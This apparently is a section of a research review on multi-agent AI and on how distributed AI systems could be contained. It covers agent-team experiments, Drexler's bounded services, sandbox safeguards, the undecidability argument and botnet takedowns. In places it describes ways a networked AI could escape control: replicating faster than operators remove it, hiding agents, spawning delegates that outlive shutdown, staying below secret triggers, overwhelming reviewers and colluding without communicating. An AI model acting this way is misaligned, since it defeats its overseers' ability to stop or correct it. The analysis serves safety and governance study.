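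Tran and Kiela tested the idea on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. An example is who was prime minister of the telephone inventor's country of birth in the year the inventor died. With 500 tokens of thinking in total, the single agent averaged 39 per cent over four models and two sets of questions, and five team designs averaged between 31 and 38 per cent. With only 100 tokens, some teams scored higher than the single agent, though no system could reason properly on so little. Teams also did well with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tran and Kiela attribute this partly to a flaw in the comparison: the single agent stopped thinking well short of its budget, while the team made several calls and so showed more thinking.

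The proof doesn't apply if no agent has all the material. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) tested this case with an unusually strict standard. A group passes only if its success rate is higher than the chance that *at least one* of several independent agents gets the right answer, when those agents together use as many tokens as the group. No method of choosing among independent answers can do better than that, so a group that does must have produced answers that its members would not have reached alone.

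Groups of four copies of one model did not beat a single agent when every copy saw the same difficult science question. The result changed when the researchers split the evidence so that the facts all the agents shared pointed to a wrong choice, while each agent also held private facts that, when combined, pointed to the right one.

| How the agents shared information | Group's accuracy | At least one independent agent right |
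|---|---|---|
| Common message board | 37% | 70% |
| Two-round debate | 69% | 70% |
| Three-round debate, with a hint that facts were split | 84% | 73% |
| Each agent passes on its private facts | 96% | 65% |

The last column varies because the groups used different amounts of computation. Debating groups did badly because some agents announced conclusions based on part of the evidence, and others adopted those conclusions without asking for the facts behind them. Groups that only passed on facts beat the strict standard by a wide margin.

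This is the clearest case of a group of AI agents doing what its members could not, but the members were weak because the researchers gave each one only some of the facts. A single agent given all the facts and an equal budget scored 94 per cent, about the same as the group using the best basic method of sharing. The group overcame the restriction on information but was not much more capable than one fully informed agent. Groups of weaker models cannot overcome even that restriction. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version of the task, debating copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while one copy with all the evidence scored 92.5 per cent.

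Outside the laboratory, information is often in separate places. A hospital may be unable to share its records with an insurer, or a pile of documents may be too large for one agent to read in full. He and colleagues tested the second case. When three agents each read a share of the documents and a fourth combined their findings, the group scored 93 per cent. The chance that at least one of the equivalent independent agents would succeed was about 17 per cent. Agents left to organise themselves scored 20 per cent, because they kept opening the same documents.

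### Copies and specialists

In almost all of these experiments, the agents were copies of one model. Such copies may read different documents or play different roles, but they have the same knowledge and blind spots.

Voting helps copies of the same model less than it would help independent agents, because copies tend to fail on the same questions and voting cannot correct a mistake that they all make. If five agents each had an independent 67 per cent chance of being right on every question, a majority of them would be right about 80 per cent of the time. In Choi and colleagues' study, the vote was right only 74.7 per cent of the time.

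Copies can nevertheless take up different jobs without instructions. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, each of four identical agents had the right to read only one message, but could transfer that right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough rights to read everything and in effect became an orchestrator. Accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for groups that could not transfer the rights. This gives some support to the idea that a network could organise itself. However, the group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, and spent about two thirds of them on waiting and negotiating. A hub that the researchers designed scored 86 per cent with roughly half as many tokens. Of the six models tested, only one formed hubs regularly.

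The same researchers trained groups on their own successful exchanges, without human-written answers. In one version, a first round of training made the group better at joint problems, although its members were no more accurate than before when tested alone. They had learned how to work together, and because the improvement was in what passed between them, it is an emergent property in the ordinary sense.

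The patchwork hypothesis, however, depends on agents with different skills, and there is far less evidence about those. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues mixed Llama with a model from another family, Qwen. Their mistakes overlapped less, but voting improved by only 0.3 of a percentage point. The researchers also found that a larger model could improve a group of smaller ones by choosing among their answers, but it had three times as many weights as they did, so this may only show the value of adding a better model. A proper test would take real specialists, say one trained for chemistry and another for contract law, set them tasks that need both, and compare them with a generalist that costs as much to run. None of these comparisons did that, so although they show that dividing work among copies of a model can help, the value of dividing skills among specialists remains mostly untested.

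### Two million agents on a public network

MoltBook is a social network on which AI agents write posts and reply to one another. By April 2026 it had more than two million agents, which made it the closest thing to the open network that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind. For *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents posing as ordinary members to post problems there and see what the other agents would do.

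The study began with 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. Two of the models that commonly ran MoltBook's agents answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent correctly on their own. Discussions on the network reached the right answer 0.14 per cent of the time, mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts got no reply.

On the 35 questions that did receive comments, the discussions were right 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 and 20.0 per cent for the two models working alone. That difference is too small to mean much, because each question accounts for nearly three percentage points and one of the models scored 14.3 per cent on these questions in one run and 8.6 per cent in another.

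In one of two easier and more revealing tests, Li and colleagues posted 103 school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so an agent had to read several to find the answer. Other agents ignored 93 of the posts. They attempted 12 solutions in comments on the other ten, and 11 were correct. In the second test, a counting game, an agent only had to read the last number and write the next. Agents left 35 of 50 posts unanswered, and only six of their 17 replies continued the count.

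The agents on MoltBook could clearly combine information, but they rarely did. Size alone did not produce collective intelligence, which counts against the idea that a large enough network will become generally capable by itself. But the agents had no particular reason to solve a stranger's problem. People also scroll past arithmetic problems on social media, even though they can run a company together. Tomašev and colleagues expect markets in which agents earn money for useful work, and a network of that kind might behave very differently.

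### Whether single models get there first

Tomašev and colleagues argued that single agents had a long way to go, because most models at the time could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. That limit no longer holds, since by late 2026 single systems often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Very long projects are less clear evidence of what a single agent can do, because many agents may work on them at once. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention one in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

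The cost argument has held up better, but firms that want cheap models don't necessarily need specialists, because a small generalist can also be cheap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a dollar today would cost at most about six cents in two years. As specialists and generalists both get cheaper, the saving from using a specialist shrinks. Once it is a fraction of a cent per job, it may not justify building the specialist and connecting it to the rest of the system. Coordination also has drawbacks, as the self-organising groups showed.

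Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend teams on mathematical grounds. They argue that a model trained on many different tasks has to settle for weights that are a compromise between them, whereas a router can send each task to an agent that has learned nothing else. In their simplified formulas, the error of a single learner shrinks with the number of training examples N as

N^(−1/D)

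where D measures the complexity of all the tasks together. The error of K specialists shrinks as

K × N^(−1/d)

where d is the complexity of the hardest single task. If D is 20, d is 5 and K is 10, the specialists have the smaller error once there are more than about 5 million examples, and their advantage then keeps growing. With fewer examples the single learner wins.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and its conclusion depends largely on three assumptions: the tasks divide perfectly, the router makes almost no mistakes, and the single learner knows nothing about how the tasks are structured. The second assumption sets aside Fodor's problem of how a modular mind gets each input to the right module. The third is doubtful for large neural networks, because Han and colleagues' ablations suggest that training produces partly separate groups of neurons for grammar, arithmetic and physical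 reasoning inside one model. If Liao and colleagues are right about the value of specialisation, a single model can gain much of that value without being split into agents.

On present evidence, a single model looks more likely than a patchwork of narrow agents to be the first to do well at most kinds of task. Its advantage is least certain for work that divides naturally into parts, or that depends on information no single agent is allowed to see.

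Groups may still matter a great deal after that point. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and AI that improves itself. They too offer an argument rather than data. They estimate that computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy that can run now, which is more copies than there are people. Each member of such a collective would already be generally intelligent, like the pilots and mechanics of an airline. The sign that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a network solving what no member could solve, would then show that many general agents can do more than one, because general intelligence would have arrived some time before.

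## Arguments about containing a system with many components

Whether having many components makes an AI system easier or harder to stop depends on how much those components rely on one another. A simple calculation gives opposite results for two systems with the same number of components.

### Necessary and replaceable components

Suppose a system has five components, and its operators have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The components might be tools in one company's product or agents on a network. If the system needs all five, the operators have to stop just one. They fail only if they stop none of them, so their chance of success is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999 per cent. If any one component can carry on alone, they have to stop all five, and their chance drops to 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With fifty such components, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

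Most systems lie somewhere between these extremes. If a system of n components works as long as at least k of them do, the operators succeed when no more than k − 1 survive. Where p is the chance of stopping each component, the probability of success is

Σ C(n, j) × (1 − p)ʲ × pⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

Here j is the number of survivors, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j survivors from n components.

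| Components in total | Components the system needs | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 99.999% |
| 5 | 3 | 99.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 59% |
| 50 | 10 | 97.5% |
| 50 | 5 | 43% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.5% |

Suppose one system needs one of its five components and another needs ten of its fifty. Both need a fifth of their components, but the larger system is much easier to stop. The operators miss a tenth of the components on average, which is five out of fifty, and they rarely miss as many as ten. In a large system, the operators will therefore probably succeed if the system needs a much larger share of its components than they miss, and probably fail if it needs a much smaller share.

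A network could also combine specialisation with copying. Suppose a team needs ten different specialists. With one agent for each job, the operators are almost certain to break up the team by eliminating at least one specialism. Their chance of doing so falls to 73 per cent with twenty interchangeable agents for each job, and to 5 per cent with fifty. Copying therefore reduces the advantage that specialisation gives the operators. But breaking up the team removes only what the specialists could do together. The remaining agents keep running, and some may be dangerous on their own.

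Isolating a system differs from stopping it because isolation fails if any one barrier fails. If a system has five connections to the outside world and each barrier independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that nothing gets out is only 59 per cent, even if the system needs all its components to work.

Companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to make components replaceable. If a service needs all five of its components, and each breaks down in 1 per cent of months, the service fails in about 5 per cent of months. If any one of the five could do the whole job, the service would fail only when all five broke down together, a chance of one in ten billion. A company that adds spare components to keep its customers happy also unintentionally makes its system harder to stop.

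### Shared failures, repair and hubs

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the calculation. If fifty agents run on one cloud computing account, closing the account stops them all. An operator with a 90 per cent chance of closing it therefore has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the system, rather than 0.5 per cent. Shared causes can also lower an operator's chances. If the obstacle that prevents the operator from disabling one necessary component also protects the other four, the operator has in effect only one attempt, and the chance of success falls from 99.999 per cent to 90 per cent.

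The calculation also assumes that the operators know about every component. One hidden agent makes no difference to a system that needs all its parts, because stopping any known part stops the whole system. But if a single agent can carry on alone, one hidden agent reduces the chance of containment to zero.

To shrink a system that can repair itself, operators have to stop agents faster than the survivors replace them. Suppose the operators stop 90 per cent of the agents every hour, and each survivor then starts new copies of itself. Fifty agents fall to about five, and those five become fifty again if each starts nine copies. The population shrinks from hour to hour if each survivor starts fewer than nine copies, and grows if each starts more.

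Finally, some components matter more than others. An orchestrator that assigns all the work may be a better target for containment than any of the agents under it. In 2000 the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási simulated removing members from networks in which most members have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. Removing 5 per cent at random hardly affected the length of the routes between the rest, while removing the best-connected 5 per cent roughly doubled it.

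Reuven Cohen and colleagues worked out, in the same year, how much of a network random removal has to destroy before the rest falls apart. For a large network with random links, the share is

1 − 1 / (A − 1)

where A is the average of the squared number of links per member, divided by the average number of links. If every agent has exactly three links, A is 9 / 3, or 3, and the network falls apart when half the agents have gone. Now suppose that 99 per cent of agents have two links and 1 per cent have 102. The average is still three, but A is 108 / 3, or 36, and random removal has to reach 97 per cent. Removing just the hubs, however, leaves agents with at most two links each, and the network breaks into short chains, with a typical agent in a chain of about five.

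This supports the idea that authorities may be able to interrupt a large network at a few places. But they need an accurate map of the network to find those places, and the agents keep running in the fragments left after the interruption. Agents on the internet can also replace a lost link by contacting someone else, which the basic model does not allow.

### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case that building advanced AI from many parts makes it safer. Its model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), consists of a large and growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. Together, they are meant to cover everything a general AI could do, up to and beyond the level of the best human experts. Some services are parts of a single product, while others are separate programs that call on one another.

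Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translator may need to know history, psychology and chemistry, but the task ends once the text is translated. A translation system therefore needs broad knowledge but doesn't need aims that outlast the job. Drexler argues that making such a system more efficient would also make it safer, because it would spend less computation on anything except translation.

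In CAIS, a collection of services develops new services. One system might design training methods, another might run tests and a third might gather complaints from users. AI could improve very quickly in this way without any system modifying itself, unlike in many accounts of dangerous AI, where an agent rewrites itself to become more intelligent. The finished products would stay fixed between releases, so testers could examine the exact version people would use.

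This arrangement gives developers several ways to control a service without understanding its inner workings. They can limit the information it receives, or restart it from a saved copy after each job so that it keeps nothing from one job to the next. They can also ask several independently built systems for proposals and have other systems check those proposals for faults. Drexler thinks diversity among the systems would make it hard for them to conspire.

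An earlier paper, Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), describes how developers might produce the specialists. They would compress a powerful AI into the smallest system that can still learn, which would remove most of its knowledge of the world, and then teach copies of it only what their jobs required. A learner that has never seen any Chinese cannot guess the contents of a Chinese dictionary, but Drexler admitted that it is much harder to judge what a system could infer from scraps of everyday knowledge.

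The same paper warns that people could build a risky system out of safe components. This is the main weakness of the case for bounded services, because long-term aims might emerge from the combined system. A company can pursue a larger market share for decades even though every clerk finishes their task by the end of the day. In 2019 Drexler accepted that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expected somebody to use the services to build a general, self-directed agent unless others actively prevented it.

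CAIS is therefore mostly an argument for making components that people don't need to contain. Drexler did not expect anyone to contain the whole collection, because he thought the capacity to develop AI would be too widespread. He hoped that strong, well-behaved services would be available first and help people defend themselves against the dangerous agents that came later.

### Whether integrated agents would win

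Drexler claimed that general agents would offer "no compelling value", since services could do everything they did. The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Another posting of the essay, *Comments on CAIS*, sums up his objection as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

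Drug development illustrates the dilemma. A service that could run the whole process would have to plan years ahead, negotiate with hospitals and respond to setbacks, so it would closely resemble the kind of agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Services that each completed one form or analysed one blood sample would be much safer, but someone would have to coordinate thousands of them, and a rival with a single capable agent might finish sooner.

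Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes a related economic argument against limiting AI to giving information while people approve and carry out every action. He argues that AI that acts on its own will be better at acting, so its owners will have an advantage over competitors who wait for a person each time. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this is why AI companies are trying to build agents, which their customers want.

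Drexler's main reply is that coordinating services is itself a service. In his view, anyone who claims that an agent could do more than a complete set of services has misunderstood what "comprehensive" means. His reply settles what services could do in principle, but not how quickly or efficiently they could do it. That probably depends on the task, as it did for the teams of agents that Kim and colleagues tested. His reply also moves the danger to the coordinator, which would need wide knowledge of the task and authority over many other systems.

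Drexler's reply about speed is stronger. He distinguishes tactical decisions, such as how to steer a vehicle around an obstacle, from strategic ones, such as whether to enter a war. Competition may force people to delegate tactical decisions, because a human would react too slowly. Strategic decisions usually allow time to compare options, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could also recommend one, so leaders would have little reason to surrender their authority. The argument is weaker where strategic decisions must also be made quickly, or where a company can save money by dismissing the people who review the AI's recommendations.

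Companies do sell general-purpose agents, which so far supports Ngo and Gwern. Even if a set of services would serve ordinary customers just as well, a government or company would still have a motive to build a powerful agent if it expected the first one to give it a lasting advantage. Drexler was more accurate about how companies would release AI, since most still train a model, test it and distribute a fixed version.

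### Safeguards between agents

Tomašev and colleagues assume that agents will exist, and they try to make the network around those agents safe. Their gateways for data and human approval of outputs belong to a plan for a sandbox, a controlled market in which agents trade services. The sandbox would have a limited number of monitored openings, because complete isolation, though safest, would make the market useless.

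Under the proposal, barriers inside the market would divide it into sub-markets. For example, an agent that runs code could contact an agent that retrieves private data only through a slow, monitored gateway. In Simon's terms, the barriers would keep the network nearly decomposable, so a problem in one part would take longer to reach the others.

The market would also have circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Possible triggers include a sudden increase in transactions between agents, one group acquiring an unusual amount of computing power, and agents inventing new tools at a much higher rate. As a mild response, the market's operators would charge the agents involved more for each transaction or limit how often they could make one. As the most severe response, they would pause all non-essential activity until investigators had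 worked out what was happening. Since agents might learn to stay just below a known limit, the operators would keep some of the triggers secret and change them.

Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legally identified owner. An agent would have to deposit money before taking on high-risk work, and would lose it if it behaved maliciously or negligently. If an agent broke the rules, the market could revoke its identity, freeze its deposit and stop it from trading.

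Tomašev and colleagues suggest that these measures could make a multi-agent system "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. They argue that regulators could supervise visible transactions instead of trying to align an opaque process inside one mind. The ablation experiments give this some support, because even locating an ability inside a single model takes much work, while recording a message between two programs is routine. But each agent still contains an opaque model, and its messages may reveal little about why it acts as it does.

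Cutting the communication channels between agents might not stop them from coordinating either. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, just by observing the market. Agents that can see one another's effects on a shared market still have a channel between them, and removing it would mean closing the market.

The plan relies on several layers of protection, including market rules, minimum standards for each agent, live monitoring and the law. If four layers each missed 10 per cent of dangerous events independently, only one event in 10,000 would get past them all. If the layers shared a weakness, such as relying on the same AI model to judge agents, an agent that fooled one layer might fool the rest, and as many as one event in ten could get through. Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers' failures must be largely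 uncorrelated. They also describe many of their measures as undeveloped, so there is no record yet of how well the combination works.

Even a good sandbox protects people only from the agents inside it. Safety checks cost money and slow agents down, which gives an advantage to owners who avoid them. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful owners charge higher prices. Certificates might sway a bank choosing an agent to handle its accounts, but they would have little effect on someone who wants an agent for fraud.

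### Leaks, delegation and responsibility

The strongest argument on the other side is that a dangerous capability could get out through any of the connections that make a network useful. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. An airline's rostering system, for example, is valuable because it can message pilots, book hotels and change flight assignments. Closing those connections reduces both the risk and the system's value, so its owners will always have a reason to open more.

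People cannot check everything that passes through a large network. If it takes 10,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, a day's actions take 83 hours to review, which would require more than ten people working eight-hour days. Ten times as many actions would require over a hundred people, who would probably approve most of them without much thought. Tomašev and colleagues add that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

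Delegation makes an agent's work harder to stop. Suppose the rostering agent passes parts of its task to three other agents, each of those passes work to three more, and so on for four rounds in total. The original request has then started 120 further processes. Stopping the first agent may leave the others running, so Tomašev and colleagues want the sandbox to keep track of everything an agent delegates. If the system recorded each handover correctly 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a complete list of all 120 would be 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 per cent. An incomplete list matters a lot only if the missing processes can continue after their parent stops, restart it or delegate further.

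Agents can also disappear, return under another name or work through a proxy. If a network became generally capable without anyone noticing, its operators might not know there was anything to stop.

Responsibility can be equally hard to assign. If a chain of forty agents causes an accident, every owner can point out that their own agent contributed only a little. Tomašev and colleagues compare the chain to a company, which a court can hold liable without deciding which employee was at fault. The comparison is helpful when the agents belong to one firm, but a temporary group of agents from ten countries has no headquarters, no bank account and no director whom a court can summon.

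A central registry would make it easier to trace agents and halt them, but it would also be a tempting target. Whoever controlled it could disable the safeguards or use them against others, including by halting every agent. Tomašev and colleagues list the network of agents itself among those that might seize control.

### Keeping three properties apart

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would rather stop people from building the most dangerous systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that autonomy, generality and high intelligence are most dangerous when one system has all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a program that answers expert questions on any subject may be general and highly intelligent but take no actions. Aguirre argues that developers should not combine all three at or above the level of top human experts until they can show that the result is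 controllable.

Aguirre allows for powerful systems built from simpler parts and cites Drexler's CAIS as a model. In such a system, no single component would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. People would make the important decisions and be able to follow what passed between the components. Generality, capability and autonomy therefore have to be judged for the whole system as well as for each part. An assembly of narrow components can become general, as Drexler intended, and someone could make it autonomous simply by removing the human approvals. Aguirre also concedes that pushing one property very far tends to increase the others.

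His proposals address two problems that the safeguards for agent networks do not solve. For systems with all three properties, he recommends strict liability, under which a developer is responsible for harm even if nobody proves carelessness. The liability would also be joint and several, so an injured person could claim from any of the companies involved, and the companies would divide the bill among themselves. A company would then benefit much less from being one small contributor among forty.

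He also wants control over the specialised chips that run advanced AI. A chip could require a new permit after every fixed amount of computation, so a system would stop when its permits stopped arriving. Several authorities could share the power to issue permits. If three out of five had to sign each one, any three could stop the system by refusing. Every agent running on such chips would depend on these permits, so the system would have a necessary part even if each agent were replaceable. The chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a network.

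Aguirre's limits on computation are another answer to Ngo's objection. A large single network may be cheaper to develop than a system of carefully assembled components, but a legal cap on the network's size would make the assembled system more practical. The cap would apply to training and to how fast a finished system could run.

A fixed limit on computation would become less effective over time, because the amount of computation needed for a given result keeps falling. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which it fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a task that needs a thousand specialised chips today would need about ten in five years, and eventually ordinary computers might be enough. He accepts that the limits would have to be tightened or replaced by other rules. He also thinks that withdrawing a capability once it has spread is exceedingly difficult, so the limits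 would have to be in place early.

### A network without an owner

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, thinks that this kind of control will fail and that a decentralised network is the safer route. He is also building one. His system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve by trial and error, and he intends to run it on computers all over the world with no central owner. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, argues that the choice between open and closed AI depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

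- whether AGI needs enormous, easily monitored data centres
- whether people can see what it is doing
- whether its self-improvement is gradual or sudden
- whether someone can copy it and use it alone
- whether a large network stays ahead of any breakaway copy
- whether AI helps attackers more than defenders
- whether those in charge are both well-meaning and competent

Goertzel argues that if AGI can run on ordinary, scattered computers, governments will have no small set of data centres to inspect and will be unable to enforce a worldwide pause. The remaining choice is then between different kinds of decentralised AI. He opposes simply publishing a model's weights, because anyone can download them and train away the safety measures. In his network, much of the intelligence would come from constant exchanges between participants and from a shared store of knowledge. A thief who copied the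 code would have a much weaker system, which would fall further behind as the network grew.

He also expects his network to be easier to inspect than a company's private model, because people could read its chains of logical reasoning. Thousands of independent observers might notice a problem that one company's testers missed. He argues that a network governed by its participants would be more likely to serve the public than a company that answers to shareholders or a state that wants to dominate its rivals.

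Goertzel acknowledges three weaknesses. A breakaway group might need an advantage in only one field, such as designing a pathogen, and no network can recall a virus after its release. A determined state might reconstruct enough of the network to use it alone. Wealthy participants might gain control of the voting, a problem he says his team has not solved.

He also wants the network to combine "the unstoppability of diffusion" with protection against breakaway copies, but these two goals are in tension. If a small fraction of the network can do little alone, authorities could disable the network by stopping enough of its computers. If a small fraction can do a great deal, the network is hard to stop, but a thief needs to copy only that fraction. The network can have both properties only if authorities can reach very few of its computers. But then nobody could stop the official network if its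 participants made a serious mistake.

Goertzel would reply that being able to inspect and correct a system matters more than being able to switch it off. That is reasonable if the participants notice problems in time and agree on what to do. But the case for his design rests on how he expects it to behave. Also, if everyone in the network can read the shared knowledge, everyone may be able to copy it, though he says a cryptographic method will address this.

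### What the undecidability proof rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. Their argument relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly predict which will happen for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would finish, and then did the opposite.

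The proof about containment shows that a perfect detector of harm would solve Turing's problem:

1. Suppose a checker could always say correctly, in a finite time, whether a given program with a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and run it where it cannot affect the outside world.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes.
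5. The checker could therefore tell whether any program T finishes, which Turing proved impossible.
6. So the checker cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it uses a strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if a control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks too much doesn't count, although it might keep people safe. Unplugging the computer involves no prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that complete isolation is an option but object that it would sacrifice the AI's benefits.

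The result also concerns every possible program, and leaves open whether people can prove something about a particular one. The paper's own comparison, with "busy beavers", illustrates this. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols of any program of its size that eventually finishes. No general procedure can identify them all. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best candidate with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because about 40 other programs remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that it was.

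Real operators may also ask an easier question, such as whether a program will send a forbidden command within the next million steps. If they know all its inputs, they can answer by running a copy in isolation for a million steps. Predicting every effect on the outside world is far harder, but that is because the world is complex, not because of Turing's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that engineers can verify only restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would need to be unrestricted to help with epidemics or poverty. This is a good reason not to expect a proof that such an AI is harmless, but it does not show that the barrier around the AI has to be as complicated as the AI itself.

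These arguments favour neither one large system nor many small ones, because each can imitate the other. A single program can run each agent in a network for a few steps in turn and pass on their messages, and a network can divide a single program's steps among its agents. A perfect checker for either kind of system would therefore work for the other, and Turing's theorem rules out both checkers.

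The architecture affects which limited guarantees engineers can try to prove. Aguirre hopes they will be able to prove, for instance, that a person can always shut a program down. Such proofs are already possible for short programs with simple properties. For one AI behind one gateway, engineers would need to verify the gateway and the shutdown mechanism. For a network, they would also need to show that no agent could restart another after the shutdown or send its work by a route that bypasses the gateway.

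## Observed attempts to stop, isolate or withdraw distributed systems

Nobody has yet had to contain a general AI spread across many components. The closest cases are criminal networks of infected computers, which police and security companies have been fighting for more than twenty years. Developers have also had some practice restricting or withdrawing a few of their own AI models and agent networks.

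### Networks of infected computers

A botnet is a set of computers that someone has infected and controls remotely, usually to steal money, send spam or attack websites. The computers are separate systems with thousands of owners, most of whom don't know they are involved. Nearly all of them run the same program, so botnets are a test of redundancy rather than specialisation.

The Emotet botnet had servers that police could find. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes several hundred of them around the world, which managed the infected computers, spread the software and served other criminal groups. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of these servers. In April they made the infected computers uninstall the software, which in effect wiped out the network. But The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law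 enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that Emotet was running again in November. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version on computers it had already infected.

The revived network was small at first, so the operation had weakened the gang considerably. But the gang still had its code and a business partner, which was enough to start again. Something similar happened with Qakbot, a botnet that the FBI and its foreign partners crippled in 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted* alleges that the botnet's leader found other ways to supply his software to criminals.

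Conficker, by contrast, kept running after it lost its operators. It began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, and every day each infected computer tried to contact 250 new internet addresses. The criminals could send new instructions by owning any one of these, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the bodies that register internet addresses formed a group to do this. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the group mostly succeeded but twice made small errors in March 2009, which the criminals used to update part of the network to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day.

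When a barrier has this many parts, each one has to be almost perfectly reliable. At the original 250 addresses a day, if each block had worked 99.99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of blocking every address for 30 days would have been 0.9999⁷⁵⁰⁰, or about 47 per cent. With more addresses a day, the chance would have been lower.

The group eventually cut off the criminals, who abandoned Conficker. Six years later, nearly a million machines still carried it. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that the centres had made no visible difference. The infection seemed to be disappearing more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran Windows XP. Some internet providers may have thought that an inactive network was not worth contacting customers about.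 The comparison may slightly understate the effect of organised clean-up, because staff at the German centre said that much of their country's response came before the centre opened. Finland, which had run a notification scheme since 2005, had consistently low infection rates.

### A delete command that few countries used

PlugX is spying software, and one version of it persisted even though defenders had a working delete command. In 2020 a hacking group that the US government links to China gave PlugX the ability to spread on USB drives. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address that this version contacted, for $7. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses were contacting Sekoia's server every day. The operators no longer had control, but anyone else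 who gained control of the server could have used the infected machines, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*.

Sekoia found that it could order the PlugX malware to delete itself. It worried about the legal problems of altering strangers' computers worldwide, so it left the decision to each country's authorities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 expressed interest in deleting them, and ten went ahead. The campaign sent delete commands to 5,539 addresses.

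American officials needed nine court warrants, the first eleven months after Sekoia took over the address. They removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Even if none of these were among the campaign's 5,539 addresses, the two figures total only about a tenth of the addresses that had been connecting each day. Addresses are a rough guide to the number of machines, since one machine can use several. Still, the command worked but evidently did not reach most of the infection, and it could not reach copies on USB drives and offline networks at all.

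PlugX is the clearest evidence that stopping a distributed system can be more a legal problem than a technical one. The delay was also partly because most governments had little at stake. They might move faster against software attacking hospitals, but they would still need someone with authority to act in each country.

### A network with no centre

The Sality botnet had no central server to seize, because its infected computers passed instructions directly to one another. It ran from 2003 until 31 August 2026. At its peak it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, and just before the end it was still sending malicious software to more than 15,000, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*. Police work against it dated back to 2017 (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). Authorities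 in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted together with the security company CrowdStrike and a non-profit organisation, the Shadowserver Foundation. They interfered with the messages that infected machines used to keep track of one another, which cut the machines off from the network and its operator.

This case gives some support to both common intuitions about distributed systems. The botnet's lack of an off switch delayed the takedown for years, but its machines' dependence on messages gave investigators a way to take it over. CrowdStrike called the operation the most complex botnet takeover it had ever conducted.

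A network like Sality is probably easier to stop than its 23-year run suggests. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports an estimate that its main method of theft in recent years brought in at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency. That sum could support one criminal with low costs, but it would not have made Sality a priority for many police forces.

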